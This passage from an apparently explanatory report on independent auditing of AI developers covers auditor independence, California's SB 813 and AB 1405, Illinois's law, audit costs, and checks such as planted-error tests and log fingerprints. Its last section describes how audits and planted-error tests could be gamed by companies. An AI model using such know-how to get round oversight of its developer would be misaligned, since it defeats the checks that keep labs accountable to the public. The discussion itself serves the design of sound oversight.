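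Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and could gain from stricter standards, but the gap matters because a company could hire the firm that helped design its safeguards, agree on a narrow audit, and still keep its pledge. People also disagree about which outsiders to trust. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk.

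Developers have also sought control over what evaluators publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, a summary of an October Reuters investigation, says that Anthropic admitted approving reports by new evaluators and that OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for recognising expert auditors, which the act calls independent verification organisations. These organisations can take payment from the companies they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The scheme is voluntary for developers (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). If an audited system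 later causes harm, a court can treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This gives developers a reason to get an audit, but also to look for a lenient auditor.

The other bill, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the bill covers, and anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The summary of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor could apparently join the company soon after it ends.

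Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that California had taken a first step towards a system with more required audits. Illinois's law does require audits. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the state can charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the act. With a change in the law, the state could use a similar fee to pay auditors and could assign them to developers by lot.

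Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea follows a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Such a body could take the choice of auditor away from individual companies, but the companies might still control the body collectively.

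### Secrets, cost and gaming

Inspectors who read a laboratory's logs could leak trade secrets or information that helps attackers. The risk is serious, since Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have already had research stolen. They suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored computers, and that different auditors examine different parts of the business. Some checks need little access. A fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the log, and a company can publish how many planted errors its reviewers caught without publishing any code.

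Restrictions on auditors can also be too strict. The Illinois General Assembly allows developers to limit an auditor's note-taking, but an auditor under such a limit would struggle to match messages against transcripts the way METR did at OpenAI.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that their lowest level of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the next $1 million or more, while the two highest could cost several million dollars a year. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, $5 million is 0.025% of revenue. Governments would also have costs. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) cites an agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the register. Experts may be harder to find than money, since Brundage and colleagues think only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of the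 most capable AI.

The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because auditors lacked objective standards, according to Citizen Portal. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Both objections are stronger against audits of what a model can do than against checks on whether a company's log is true. A fingerprint works the same way for any model's log, although testers would have to update their planted errors as agents began to make different mistakes.

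A harder problem is that staff who expect an inspector to read their notes may stop writing down doubts that would be useful to colleagues. Software can record some facts, such as which files a reviewer opened and for how long. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Neither measure helps if people discuss their doubts only by phone. Tests with planted errors are less vulnerable to this problem because their results don't depend on what reviewers write about their own work.

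But if regulators fined companies whose reviewers caught fewer than 80% of planted errors, companies would train reviewers to spot planted errors, which might not resemble real ones. Testers could make this harder by keeping the errors secret and basing them on real faults that reviewers had missed. Inspectors could also count the real faults that turn up after approval. If reviewers caught 95% of planted errors while customers kept finding as many faults as before, the planted errors would probably be too easy to spot.
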